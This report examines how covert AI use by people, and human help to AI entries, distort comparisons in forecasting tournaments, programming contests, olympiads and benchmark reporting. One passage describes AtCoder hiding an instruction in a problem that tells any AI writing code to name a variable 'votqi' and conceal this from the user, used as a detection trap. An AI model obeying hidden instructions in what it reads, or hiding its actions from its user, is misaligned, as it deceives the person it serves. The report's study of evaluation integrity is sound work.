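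Researchers can use questionnaires and records of ordinary work without asking anyone to give up AI. METR thinks carefully designed questions could still be useful, although developers in its first study misjudged even whether AI was making them faster. Records can show how people use AI, but heavy users may differ from others in skill or the kind of work they do. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using companies' gradual rollouts of new tools. If some teams get a tool earlier for reasons unrelated to their ability, researchers can compare them with teams that are still waiting. Where everyone already uses AI, this comparison shows only what the new tool adds.

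In its November 2026 comparison of two Claude models, METR gave participants a fixed task, which was to speed up a program that trains a model. All participants had AI, so the result can't be compared with the developer studies' estimates.

Another recent METR project had no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staff surveys and computing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

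This approach avoids refusals and secret AI use in a control group, but it makes it harder to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when the team included models from other companies. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check how the team reached its conclusions.

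## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a company will file to go public by March. The organisers score each forecast once they know the outcome. Metaculus, a website that has collected public forecasts for about twelve years, uses logarithmic scores. If a bot gave probability b to what actually happened and a person gave it probability h, the bot's *head-to-head score* against that person is

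100 × ln(b / h)

Suppose the bot gave an event a 40% chance and the person gave it 80%. If the event happens, the bot scores −69. If it doesn't, the bot scores +110, because it gave that outcome 60% and the person gave it 20%. A score of zero means they were equally accurate.

Nobody can look up the answer to an unresolved question, and the answer can't have leaked into a model's training data. But a forecaster can still do well by copying other forecasters. *AI Forecasting Benchmark* (christian, 2025), a Metaculus announcement, reported that the site's community forecast would have come second in the bot tournament of late 2024. The community forecast is a median of all users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones, and a bot could match it by reading that number from a web page.

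### Rules for the bots

Metaculus has run tournaments for bots since July 2024. The rules of its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* forbid having a human in the loop and require each bot to post a comment explaining every forecast. Each user may enter one bot for prizes. Bot makers must be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and must let Metaculus inspect the code.

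Metaculus's 2024 rules define "no human in the loop" more fully than its short list for 2026. The owner's personal forecast on a question may not influence the bot's. The bot must submit its forecasts through a program, although the owner may start that program by hand each day. Owners may improve their bots during the season, but they may not preview a bot's answers to open or upcoming questions and then change the bot.

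The ban on previewing stops owners from using the prompt to steer a forecast they have already seen. Suppose an owner sees the bot give 10% to an event the owner thinks is likely, and changes the forecast by adding a line to the prompt about paying more attention to recent polls. The same line would be legitimate if the owner had written it after studying questions that had already closed, so an inspector who reads only the final prompt can't tell whether the owner broke the rule.

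| Rule | What it prevents | How far Metaculus can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission by program | People typing or pasting in forecasts | It can see how a forecast arrived, but a program can send a number that a person chose |
| No influence from the owner's forecast | Owners steering the bot on a particular question | Only if the code or logs contain instructions about that question |
| No previewing and then changing the bot | Owners correcting answers they dislike | Hardly at all, because owners can run the bot privately |
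| Short question windows | Owners having time to research a question and step in | It sets the windows itself, but an owner who is awake can still act |
| Hidden community forecasts | Bots copying the crowd | Fully on its own site, but not on other sites |
| A comment with each forecast | Forecasts without any stated reasoning | It can see that a comment exists, but a model can write reasons for any number |
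| Disclosure of code or method | Secret instructions and undisclosed methods | Code shows what a program can do, but not whether the same version ran all season |

Metaculus has changed the question windows more than any other safeguard. In the first tournament, five to ten questions opened at 10:30 each morning and stayed open for 24 hours, which gave owners most of a day to interfere. In January 2025, Metaculus began opening questions at random times and closing some after one or two hours. According to christian, this was meant to reinforce the rule against a human in the loop. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the 2026 schedule, in which a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. To step in on all 297 scored questions, an owner would have needed to be on call around the clock.

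Short windows protect a bot's average score much better than its rank, because an owner could still change the ranking by stepping in on two questions. The winning bot in 2026, GreeneiBot2, finished 149 points ahead of the runner-up, out of a total of 5,442. The best bot of late 2024 gave a 20% chance that house prices in Virginia Beach would rise at least 4%, while the professional forecasters gave a 75% chance. Prices did rise that much, so an owner who had changed the bot's 20% to 75% would have gained 100 × ln(0.75 / 0.20), or 132 points. Two corrections of that size would have put the 2026 runner-up in first place.

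Disclosure rules have become stricter. In 2024, prize winners could supply a description of their bot instead of its code, but the 2026 rules also allow code inspection. Makers must now also answer a survey about their methods to stay eligible for prizes. Outsiders still rely largely on what makers choose to publish. GreeneiBot2 is not open source, and the best open-source bot came 11th. Metaculus relayed the description of GreeneiBot2 given by its maker, but did not present it as an explanation of the bot's success.

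The bots that Metaculus runs itself are the entries best protected against human help. In spring 2026 it entered more than 60, which shared one prompt and differed mainly in the model they used. Each typically searched the news, made five forecasts and submitted a combination of them. Metaculus left the bots unchanged all season. One of these simple bots won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second the following season, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173.

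Better software probably explains most of the lead that other makers' bots now have. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) estimated that a good harness was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. But secret help from owners would also put those bots ahead, and the scores don't show which explanation is right. Metaculus could find out by running the top ten bots on its own machines for a few weeks, as First Proof did with its mathematics entries.

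### The professional panel

The human side is ten people whom Metaculus calls Pro Forecasters. Metaculus chooses them for their record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly, and it pays them so that the questions get enough attention. The Pros answer only some of the bots' questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus drew these at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, with some adjustments to spread out the work. Both sides answered 99 questions that Metaculus could score.

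The Pros had three days for each question and worked in a private area of the site. The bots answered the same question during the last hour and a half of those three days. Only the last forecast before the close counted, so a Pro who kept updating could use the same news as the bots. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

Metaculus has not always chosen the Pros' questions at random. In late 2024 it gave them questions that seemed a little harder and more uncertain than the rest. In early 2025 it picked their questions by hand to cover varied themes, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. Random selection is better because it prevents the organisers from favouring either side, even by accident.

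Metaculus compares the two sides as teams, taking the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions and an average on numerical ones. It picks the ten bots for their team by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't join through luck on the shared questions. The median also limits the damage from cheating, since an owner who secretly corrects one bot can move the median of ten forecasts only slightly.

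Metaculus has published no instructions to the Pros about using AI, and its page introducing them describes their records and past projects but does not mention AI use. In May 2026, Metaculus wrote that human forecasters, "including Pros", use language models. When the Pros extended their lead in mid-2025, Metaculus suggested that better AI tools might have sped up their research, but the Pros it asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's ways of forecasting. The general competition rules in Metaculus (2025) let human entrants use AI as long as their final forecasts "reflect their own decisions and understanding".

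There is no sign that anyone asked the Pros to avoid AI, so their use of it is not covert, but it makes their scores a current-practice baseline. A win for the Pros therefore doesn't show that they would win without AI. The effect of AI on their accuracy could be large. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%, although experts may gain less than those participants did. Metaculus could learn a lot with little effort by having each Pro note, for each question, whether they consulted AI and whether they changed their forecast afterwards.

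### From a clear lead to a near tie

In the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots competed on 402 questions, and ten Pros answered 122 of them. After giving less weight to overlapping questions, Metaculus based the comparison on 96. The bot "team" was a single bot, pgodzinai, because it had done so much better than the others on the remaining questions. It scored −8.9 against the Pros, about what a forecaster would score by randomly answering 30% or 70% when the true chance was always 50%.

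The Pros' lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but this was only weak evidence that the two sides were equal. The 95% interval ran from −18.8 to 1, so the data fit a large human lead much better than a bot lead. The Pros' median also beat each of the 32 bots that answered more than half of the shared questions.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
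| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In spring 2026 the gap between the Pros and the bots almost closed. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.247). The leading bots mostly used versions of GPT-5 available early in the year, so the result doesn't cover models released since. In November 2026, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* still credited the Pros with winning every season so far. This matches the scores but overstates how certain the latest win was.

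A different mix of questions doesn't explain the change. The 2026 comparison had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which bots had done especially badly in 2025. But if the bots had repeated their mid-2025 score on each type of question, they would have scored −18.7 on the 2026 mix, hardly better than −20.0.

The two teams' forecasts also became much more alike. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of the bots' score across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. This would happen if the bots improved, if the questions got easier, if the Pros consulted the same models as the bots, or if both teams read the same public forecasts. Better bots are probably the main cause, because the models improved so much over that year, but Metaculus would need records of what the Pros consulted to rule out the other explanations.

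The individual scores look better for people. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and two bots beat the tenth Pro. However, the Pros could read each other's forecasts and discuss the questions, while the bots' forecasts were hidden. Because each Pro could learn from nine other experts, the ranking probably exaggerates how well a professional working alone would do against a bot. This doesn't make the team comparison unfair, as long as readers understand that the Pros conferred.

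Metaculus also keeps a live ranking of models that answer with a fixed prompt, and there the gap between humans and AI is still wide. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 15.9, while two human baselines, apparently the Pros and the community forecast, scored 34.2 and 24.4. The live ranking measures models with simple software, whereas the bot team consists of the best systems that outside makers could build. Anyone quoting a Metaculus result should therefore specify which kind of AI entry it describes.

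### Copying through public forecasts

The 2024 rules explicitly allow bots to use public forecasts, on Metaculus or elsewhere, because human forecasters can read them too. Three of the winning bot makers who answered a survey in late 2024 had their bots check for related forecasts. This isn't human help as defined here, since nobody made those forecasts for the bot, but the bot's score then partly measures the skill of the people whose forecasts it used.

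Metaculus has dealt with the problem mainly by choosing questions whose answers are hard to copy. In 2024, it favoured questions that people weren't already forecasting elsewhere. When it shared questions with a contest for people, it asked the bots before revealing the community forecast. It also gave a question half the normal weight the first time it was repeated and a third the second time, partly because participants could see how others had answered the earlier version.

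This defence may have weakened. For spring 2026, Metaculus planned to take most questions from its public feed to compare the bots with the community. In its report on the results, it described hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but not the community's forecasts. For the summer season, Metaculus announced a mix of public questions and questions written for the tournament.

If the community forecast was visible, a bot could tie with the community by copying it, so a claim that bots have caught up with the community would mean little. The comparison with the Pros is less affected, because they could see the same forecast. But copying would pull both teams towards that forecast and make the gap between them look smaller, whichever team was better.

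Organisers can measure how well copying works by entering a program that only copies public forecasts. For each question, it would find the most similar question with a public forecast and submit the latest one. A bot that can't beat this program has shown that it can search, but not that it can judge what will happen.

People can also use forecasts from bots. Metaculus publishes the bots' comments after a question closes, which is too late to affect that question but could help people with similar ones. People can also get an AI forecast while a question is open. Scott Alexander tried a commercial forecasting system for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It produced a probability with reasons and 212 sources in five minutes for $8. Someone who submits that probability under their own name may not have broken a rule if they understand and agree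 with it, but no organiser can check whether they do.

The Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for people, ranks people and bots together. Bots may enter but can't win prizes, and the general rules let people use AI. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, considers the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart. The ranking doesn't measure how close they would be if the people had worked without AI, and luck also plays a large part because there are only about fifty questions.

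A bot's rank in a mixed crowd depends heavily on which participants the organisers count. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the same Cup, which Metaculus reports as the top 3% of 1,130 people, but also as 33rd of the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The smaller group is the fairer comparison, because many of the others hardly took part.

Some contests encourage people to enter a bot as well as compete themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), for example, invited entrants to create a bot account. Someone who runs both can read the bot's forecast before making their own, or adjust the bot after deciding what they think. The ranking would then show the person and the bot as separate entries even though they had influenced each other. Organisers who want to compare people with AI should keep forecasts hidden until a question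 closes and ask every human entrant how they used AI. A contest held for fun can reasonably skip these steps, but its ranking is then poor evidence of how well people or AI forecast.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with members of the public and with *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in past tournaments. It generates half of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and takes the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. AI systems have overtaken the public on this test. According to Metaculus, the median member of the public fell from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in the year to October 2025.

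By July 2026, several systems were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from Cassi AI (p = 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy), and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first from a named maker to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

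The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The superforecasters never answered the questions on which newer AI systems were scored, so the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare the two. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Metaculus avoids the problem by giving humans and AI systems the same questions each season, but its human forecasters then have access to the latest AI.

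AI help is less of a concern with an old baseline. The institute's announcement gives no rule on AI for the superforecasters, but any AI help they had in 2024 probably changed their predictions less than it would now, because the models available then were much weaker forecasters. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, when the choice of rule would matter much more. Allowing AI would make the superforecasters a baseline for current practice, like the Pros. If the institute bans it, it has to find a way to enforce the ban on people who may do their research at home over several days.

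Copying is also easier on ForecastBench than in the early Metaculus tournaments, because every market question comes from a site where other people are forecasting. Systems on the main leaderboard may use tools and extra information, which could include the current market price. A system that adjusted that price slightly could appear to be excellent at forecasting world events. The July announcement gives one ranking and doesn't separate systems that saw the crowd's forecast from those that did not, so Cassi's lead on market questions could partly reflect the skill of the people trading in those markets.

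AI systems are less likely to copy human forecasts on questions generated from data series, since most of these questions have no crowd forecast. The AI systems did even better on them, with 17 submissions ranking above the superforecasters in preliminary results. But these questions mostly test looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which the institute considers well suited to language models. An AI lead on them therefore shows less about how well AI can judge new and unusual events.

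## Programming contests and the mathematical olympiad

In a programming contest, people write short programs that solve puzzles, and software tests each program. Finalists in a major championship work in a supervised room without phones, so their results are among the cleanest human baselines available. The AI systems compared with them usually run on their developers' own computers, where contest officials can't watch. Most contestants never reach a final. They compete online from home, where they can easily open a chatbot, and developers who give a model a contest rating are comparing it with these people.

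### Finals in a supervised room

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three. At the World Finals, each team shares one workstation for five hours. ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026) bans electronic devices from the team area. ICPC Thailand, which runs a national contest, bans items including digital watches, flash drives and contestants' own keyboards. Its teams have no internet access but may use up to 25 pages of printed notes.

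These rules keep out second phones, and teamwork adds some protection, as it did in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition. The main limit of such a baseline is that it covers only champions. A system that beats every finalist is clearly exceptional, but one that comes last among them might still be better than nearly all programmers.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

The ICPC held its 2025 finals in Baku on 4 September, with 139 teams and 12 problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered AI systems on a separate track, with the same problems and five-hour limit. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's Gemini solved 10. The best human team solved 11 and the next two solved 10 each, according to the ICPC (2025) scoreboard.

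In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) describe Google's entry. Gemini competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes, and its total time would have put it second among the university teams. It also solved a problem that no university team solved.

OpenAI's entry may have had looser conditions. Commenters on a blog post by jonathanirvings quoted ICPC's page about the entry, which described a "special AI test environment added to the Local Judge" (the software that tests the programs). The page also said that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The quoted passages don't specify which restrictions didn't apply to OpenAI. One commenter wondered what the "ICPC oversight" mentioned on the page had involved.

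From the submissions, the ICPC could tell which programs arrived, when, and whether they worked, but not how the companies had produced them. In its announcement, Google acknowledges that the ICPC's review confirmed the company's solutions but "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word on who chose its submissions. Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, who wrote that GPT-5 and an experimental model both generated solutions and the experimental model chose which to submit. Another OpenAI researcher told Willison that the models could run code but had no internet access. Lin and Cheng write that several Gemini agents proposed solutions to each problem, tested them and improved them based on all the attempts. They don't say whether a person had any part in the final choice.

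OpenAI solved 12 problems with 20 submissions, getting 11 right on the first try and the hardest on the ninth. Gemini solved 10 with 17 submissions, according to one of the commenters. The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solved nine with 20. So neither company was submitting large numbers of guesses. But a system that gets 11 problems right on the first try has probably discarded many worse programs, and the submission record would look the same whether a model or an expert had discarded them.

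Having an expert choose among a system's answers would probably help less in a programming contest than in First Proof, where OpenAI's staff picked among written proofs. A system can run its programs on test cases and discard the programs that fail, but it has no equally simple test for a proof. A hint would still help on a problem where the system is stuck. If someone at OpenAI had suggested a new approach after the eighth failure on the hardest problem, the score could have risen from 11, which tied the best human team, to a perfect 12. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but the ICPC's review could not have ruled it out.

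There has been no newer final to compare. The ICPC's draft schedule of July 2026 put the next World Finals on 19 November, but the ICPC now lists the event for 4–9 April 2027, still under the name 2026 World Finals. The organisers therefore have time to arrange to run the AI entries themselves, or at least to ask for full logs. They may find this awkward, because some of the likely entrants sponsor the contest. NWERC's *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026* lists Google Cloud and Google DeepMind among the ICPC's global sponsors.

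### People against AI at AtCoder

AtCoder, a Japanese contest company, holds its World Tour Finals in two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants work on one optimisation problem, such as planning efficient routes, and keep looking for better solutions. The algorithm division has several problems with definite right answers. For 2026, AtCoder planned to bring 12 finalists in each division to Tokyo.

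OpenAI's system first took part in the ten-hour heuristic final of July 2025. It came second to Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. SegmentFault reports that Dębiak won by about 9.5% and that AtCoder gave all competitors the same hardware. The identical hardware can't have made their computing power equal, since a model of this size presumably ran on OpenAI's servers. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) links to one set of standings with OpenAI's entry and one without, so the system's result didn't push any finalist down the official ranking.

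In 2026 the algorithm final also included an AI entry, which won. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. AtCoder had offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and came first.

The wide margin depended on two problems. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, problems A and B were worth 900 points each, C was worth 1,500, and D and E were worth 2,500 each. The system solved the first three quickly, but after two hours it had failed several times on D and E. With only A, B and C, it would have finished with 3,300 points, behind the best human, but also solving either D or E was enough to win. It solved D after about three hours and E later. If anyone had wanted to help the system, one good hint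 on either problem could have changed who won.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the event's livestream that the system was a model with a small harness that let it use more computing power, and that it had no internet access. Spectators could see failed attempts as they happened, which makes the result more convincing than an announcement made afterwards. But the public record doesn't show what happened between those attempts, and the description of the system came from OpenAI, which built it and also sponsored the event.

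### The olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a supervised contest for school students, who write proofs by hand. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score on its problems. Google DeepMind's result was officially certified, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*.

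Official grading shows that a proof is correct, but not how a company obtained it. In 2025, the IMO's organisers said they could not validate the companies' methods, including the amount of computing power used and whether people had been involved. Human involvement matters more in mathematics than in programming, since an expert may have chosen which proof to hand in, as happened in First Proof.

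In July 2026, the Chinese technology companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had each scored 100% on that year's olympiad problems, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). A perfect score is harder to attribute to a lucky choice among weak proofs, because all six answers have to be right, but it doesn't show that the models worked without human help.

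The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest in programming. In August 2026, Xu Qiwen of China placed first among nearly 400 contestants with 498.27 points out of 600, according to *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (Global Times, 2026). A system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). It ran during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students.

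Running the system during the contest was a good choice, because published solutions could not have been in its training data. However, it beat Xu by 37 points, and each of the six problems is worth 100, so help on part of one problem could have produced that lead. Its lead over the gold-medal threshold of 361.12 is much safer, because the system would still have been above the threshold without its points from any one problem.

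### Equal time, unequal computing power

Companies often say that their systems competed under the same time limit as people. The elapsed time is the same, but a company can run many copies of a model at once. If it runs ten copies on each of 12 problems for five hours, the copies do 600 hours of work, while a team of three students does 15 and has to share a keyboard. Even if the students knew all the answers, they would struggle to match Gemini's eight solutions in 45 minutes, because they could type only one program at a time.

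In Ginsburg's results, a small Nemotron model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems before special training and 291 after it. When software made it generate, test and refine many different solutions, it scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. This extra computing added 177 points, more than the 161 from training.

Software can generate many candidate answers and choose among them without human help, but "the same conditions as the students" is then too strong a description. Limiting submissions doesn't solve the problem either. In AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final, contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, which limited them to about 120 in ten hours, but a system could still test thousands of programs privately and submit only the best.

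The difference is larger in longer contests. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the contest runs over two days and accepts no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. People need to sleep during that break and a model doesn't, so organisers should decide in advance whether the AI entry has to stop too. They could also limit spending, as Epoch AI did when it allowed each model $300 per problem.

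Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, entered an agent in an open online heuristic contest on AtCoder and came first, ahead of 804 people. The company spent $1,300 on computing, which is little for a company but a lot for a student who enters contests as a hobby. AtCoder's rules at the time allowed contestants to use AI in moderation, so the people the agent beat weren't an AI-free baseline. They could ask a chatbot for help but could not run an automated system of the same kind as Sakana AI's.

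### Rules for online rounds

Online contests have rules against AI, but nobody supervises contestants in person to enforce them. Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, published a rule in September 2024 in a post by its founder, MikeMirzayanov. Contestants could use AI to translate a problem, as long as the AI didn't summarise or interpret it. They could use code completion for syntax and small suggestions, but not for the main logic of a solution. They could not otherwise give an AI system the problem, a summary of it or any part of it.

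AtCoder's rules are stricter, and they have spread to harder contests as AI has improved. In November 2024 the company tightened its ban on AI for its Beginner and Regular Contests. It left out the Grand Contests, its most difficult, because it planned to use only problems that AI couldn't solve in them (AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* (2024)). The upper division of the Regular Contests was also exempt until AI could solve many of its easier problems. By October 2025 the ban covered the Grand Contests too, according to AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025).

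| Contest | AI that contestants may use |
|---|---|
| Codeforces rated rounds (September 2024 rule) | Direct translation, and code completion for syntax and minor suggestions |
| AtCoder Beginner, Regular and Grand Contests (since October 2025) | Translation only, with a prompt that AtCoder supplies |
| AtCoder short heuristic contests (since August 2026) | Named code-completion features, but no chatbot for solving, coding or testing |
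| AtCoder long heuristic contests (June 2025 rule) | Most uses, but not highly automated generation and selection of solutions |

The fixed translation prompt is sensible because it prevents contestants from asking for a translation that also explains the problem, and anyone who later has to show their chat history can prove that they followed the rule. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) also names the permitted code completion features of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains.

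AtCoder's late ban on AI in the Grand Contests also affects its supervised finals. The company chose the 2026 algorithm finalists by their results in the 2025 Grand Contests, which the ban didn't cover for most of that year. Using a chatbot unnoticed is harder in a supervised final than at home, so the scores in Tokyo are still good evidence of what those 12 people can do, but they may not have been the 12 best unaided programmers. The effect on selection was probably small, since AtCoder had been trying to choose problems that AI couldn't solve.

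### How much cheating is there?

Contest organisers have better data on cheating than most researchers because they hold every program contestants have submitted, but the public evidence is mostly qualitative. AtCoder tightened its rules in November 2024 because many users were unhappy and enjoyed the contests less. At the time, it judged that AI's overall effect on ratings was "not significant at present". That judgement is weak evidence of AI's effect on ratings today, because it is two years old and OpenAI's system has since beaten all of AtCoder's algorithm finalists.

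In April 2026, AtCoder seems to have tried to catch contestants using AI by hiding an instruction in a problem. In *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI*, the contestant xhsy20231024 (2026) describes copying a problem from a Beginner Contest and finding a hidden sentence in it. It was an instruction for any AI generating code to name a variable "votqi" and not to mention this to the user. The sentence had disappeared by the end of the contest.

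An honest programmer would almost never choose the name "votqi" by chance, so the trap should produce few false accusations. It misses anyone who reads the code before submitting it, photographs the problem or uses a model that ignores the instruction. It also works only until people hear about it, and xhsy20231024 urged readers to tell their friends to delete the sentence. The number of programs containing "votqi" would therefore be a minimum for how many people cheated on that problem.

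### Separate rankings for people and AI

A separate contest for people who want to use AI will give some of them less reason to cheat in the human one. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) says the company is considering splitting its long heuristic contests into a human-only division and one that allows AI. The company asked users for their views in a survey.

The plan follows a problem with the existing rule. In June 2025, AtCoder (2025) banned highly automated uses of AI from heuristic contests because it feared a "pay-to-win" system in which the richest contestants could buy the best results. It still let people work with AI interactively. But a modern chatbot might write several programs, test them and keep the best without the user knowing. AtCoder first proposed to allow such services because users can't easily know how they work. It then crossed out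 that passage and promised to state clearly whether automatic improvement loops are allowed.

If two divisions worked on the same problem, organisers could also compare the best results with and without AI. The difference would show how far people using ordinary AI tools had moved ahead of the best unaided entries. It wouldn't be a clean measure of uplift, because contestants would choose their own division and the strongest might prefer one of them.

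A separate AI division doesn't stop people from secretly using AI in the human one, however. Someone who wants to pass as a brilliant unaided programmer gains nothing from winning the AI division, and the human division would still run online. Separate standings do keep a company's system from taking a prize or a place from a person, as at AtCoder's 2025 final, but readers who combine the two lists still need to know that both sides followed the rules.

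AtCoder offered the five problems from its 2026 algorithm final to the public in an online contest that didn't count towards anyone's rating and hid the standings until the end (AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*). Online participants had little to gain from using AI secretly, and their results had no effect on the supervised final.

### What covert AI use does to ratings

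A contest rating summarises how well someone does against other people with ratings. In the Elo system, which is best known from chess, a player rated R should beat an opponent rated Q with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

An AI entry that beats its opponents two times in three has odds of two to one, which corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. If those opponents are rated 2400, the entry is rated about 2520. Programming sites use their own formulas based on finishing places in a contest, but they also compare a contestant's results with those expected against the rest of the field.

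If the opponents secretly use AI and play as if they were rated 2600, an entry that still beats them two times in three is really playing at about 2720. Its calculated rating is still 2520, which is 200 points too low, because the formula uses the opponents' official ratings. The error is smaller if only some opponents cheat, as the table shows for an entry that wins two-thirds of its games overall.

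| Share of opponents playing at 2600 instead of 2400 | Calculated rating | True level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2520 | 2520 |
| 10% | 2520 | about 2540 |
| 50% | 2520 | about 2630 |
| All | 2520 | about 2720 |

The example assumes that the opponents started cheating recently. If they used AI in every contest, their own ratings would climb to 2600 and the AI entry's would reach 2720. The AI entry's rating would then be correct, but readers would misjudge how it compares with unaided humans. They would think that people rated 2600 had reached that level by themselves, and that the AI was only slightly better than those people.

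Contestants who cheat with AI also lower the ratings of honest contestants. Someone whose true level is 2400 may fall to 2300 after repeatedly finishing behind cheaters. An AI entry that beats this person two times in three then gets a rating of 2420 instead of 2520. Cheating can therefore make an AI look weaker even in a contest where none of its opponents cheats, because their ratings still reflect earlier contests where others did.

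Human help for the AI entry has the opposite effect and raises its rating, and organisers can't separate the two errors from the rating alone. A developer could avoid most covert AI use by rating its model on contests from before ChatGPT, but those problems and their solutions may be in the model's training data. A sounder method is to bring a few dozen rated programmers into a supervised room and give them and the AI entry a new set of problems. If people rated 2400 online performed at about 2300 there, organisers would have some evidence of how much AI had inflated the online ratings, though nerves and an unfamiliar keyboard could explain part of the drop.

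## What a report must disclose and how to read it

Readers can correct a comparison for covert AI use or human help only if the report contains the facts they need, and few reports do. Wei and colleagues' review of human baselines includes a checklist for planning and reporting them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists several common faults, citing their work. Samples are often too small, tests shortened for people are hard to compare with the full version, and some developers claim that a model is "above human average" without specifying which humans.

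*HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 included a human baseline and 47 of those gave a score, but only one gave the time limit for the people who took the test. The review recorded 14 details about each report, including recruitment and setting, but had no separate entry for permitted tools or AI use, so even an audit of baselines can fail to check for contamination.

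### What STREAM covers

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities in the documents that AI developers publish with new models. McCaslin and colleagues refined its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts. Developers get a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

Three of the criteria concern human baselines. The first covers the number of participants, their qualifications and their recruitment. The second covers their scores and any differences between their test and the AI's. AI use comes up only in the third, which covers testing conditions. Developers must give the time limit and the resources that people could use, and for full credit must also report any problems they noticed, such as participants who ignored instructions. None of the three covers how the organisers enforced a ban on AI, how they looked for breaches, how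 reliable their method was, or how the score changes without the participants they suspected.

The example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show exemplary reporting has this gap. In it, fifteen fictional experts work remotely for up to eight hours, with unrestricted internet access except for AI tools, and earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The example includes their average time per question and their ratings of their own effort, but not whether anyone checked for AI use. This criterion puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because they have to publish an embarrassing number that they could have avoided by never looking for AI use. A better rule would require every developer to report what checks it made, or that it made none.

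STREAM is more thorough on the AI side. It requires developers to describe the prompts, tools, surrounding software and number of runs, and how they sampled the answers. But a comparison can be fully disclosed and still be unfair. In another of the invented examples, the developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. This is a reasonable way to find the most dangerous answer a model can give, but it would be unfair in a comparison with people who submit one answer.

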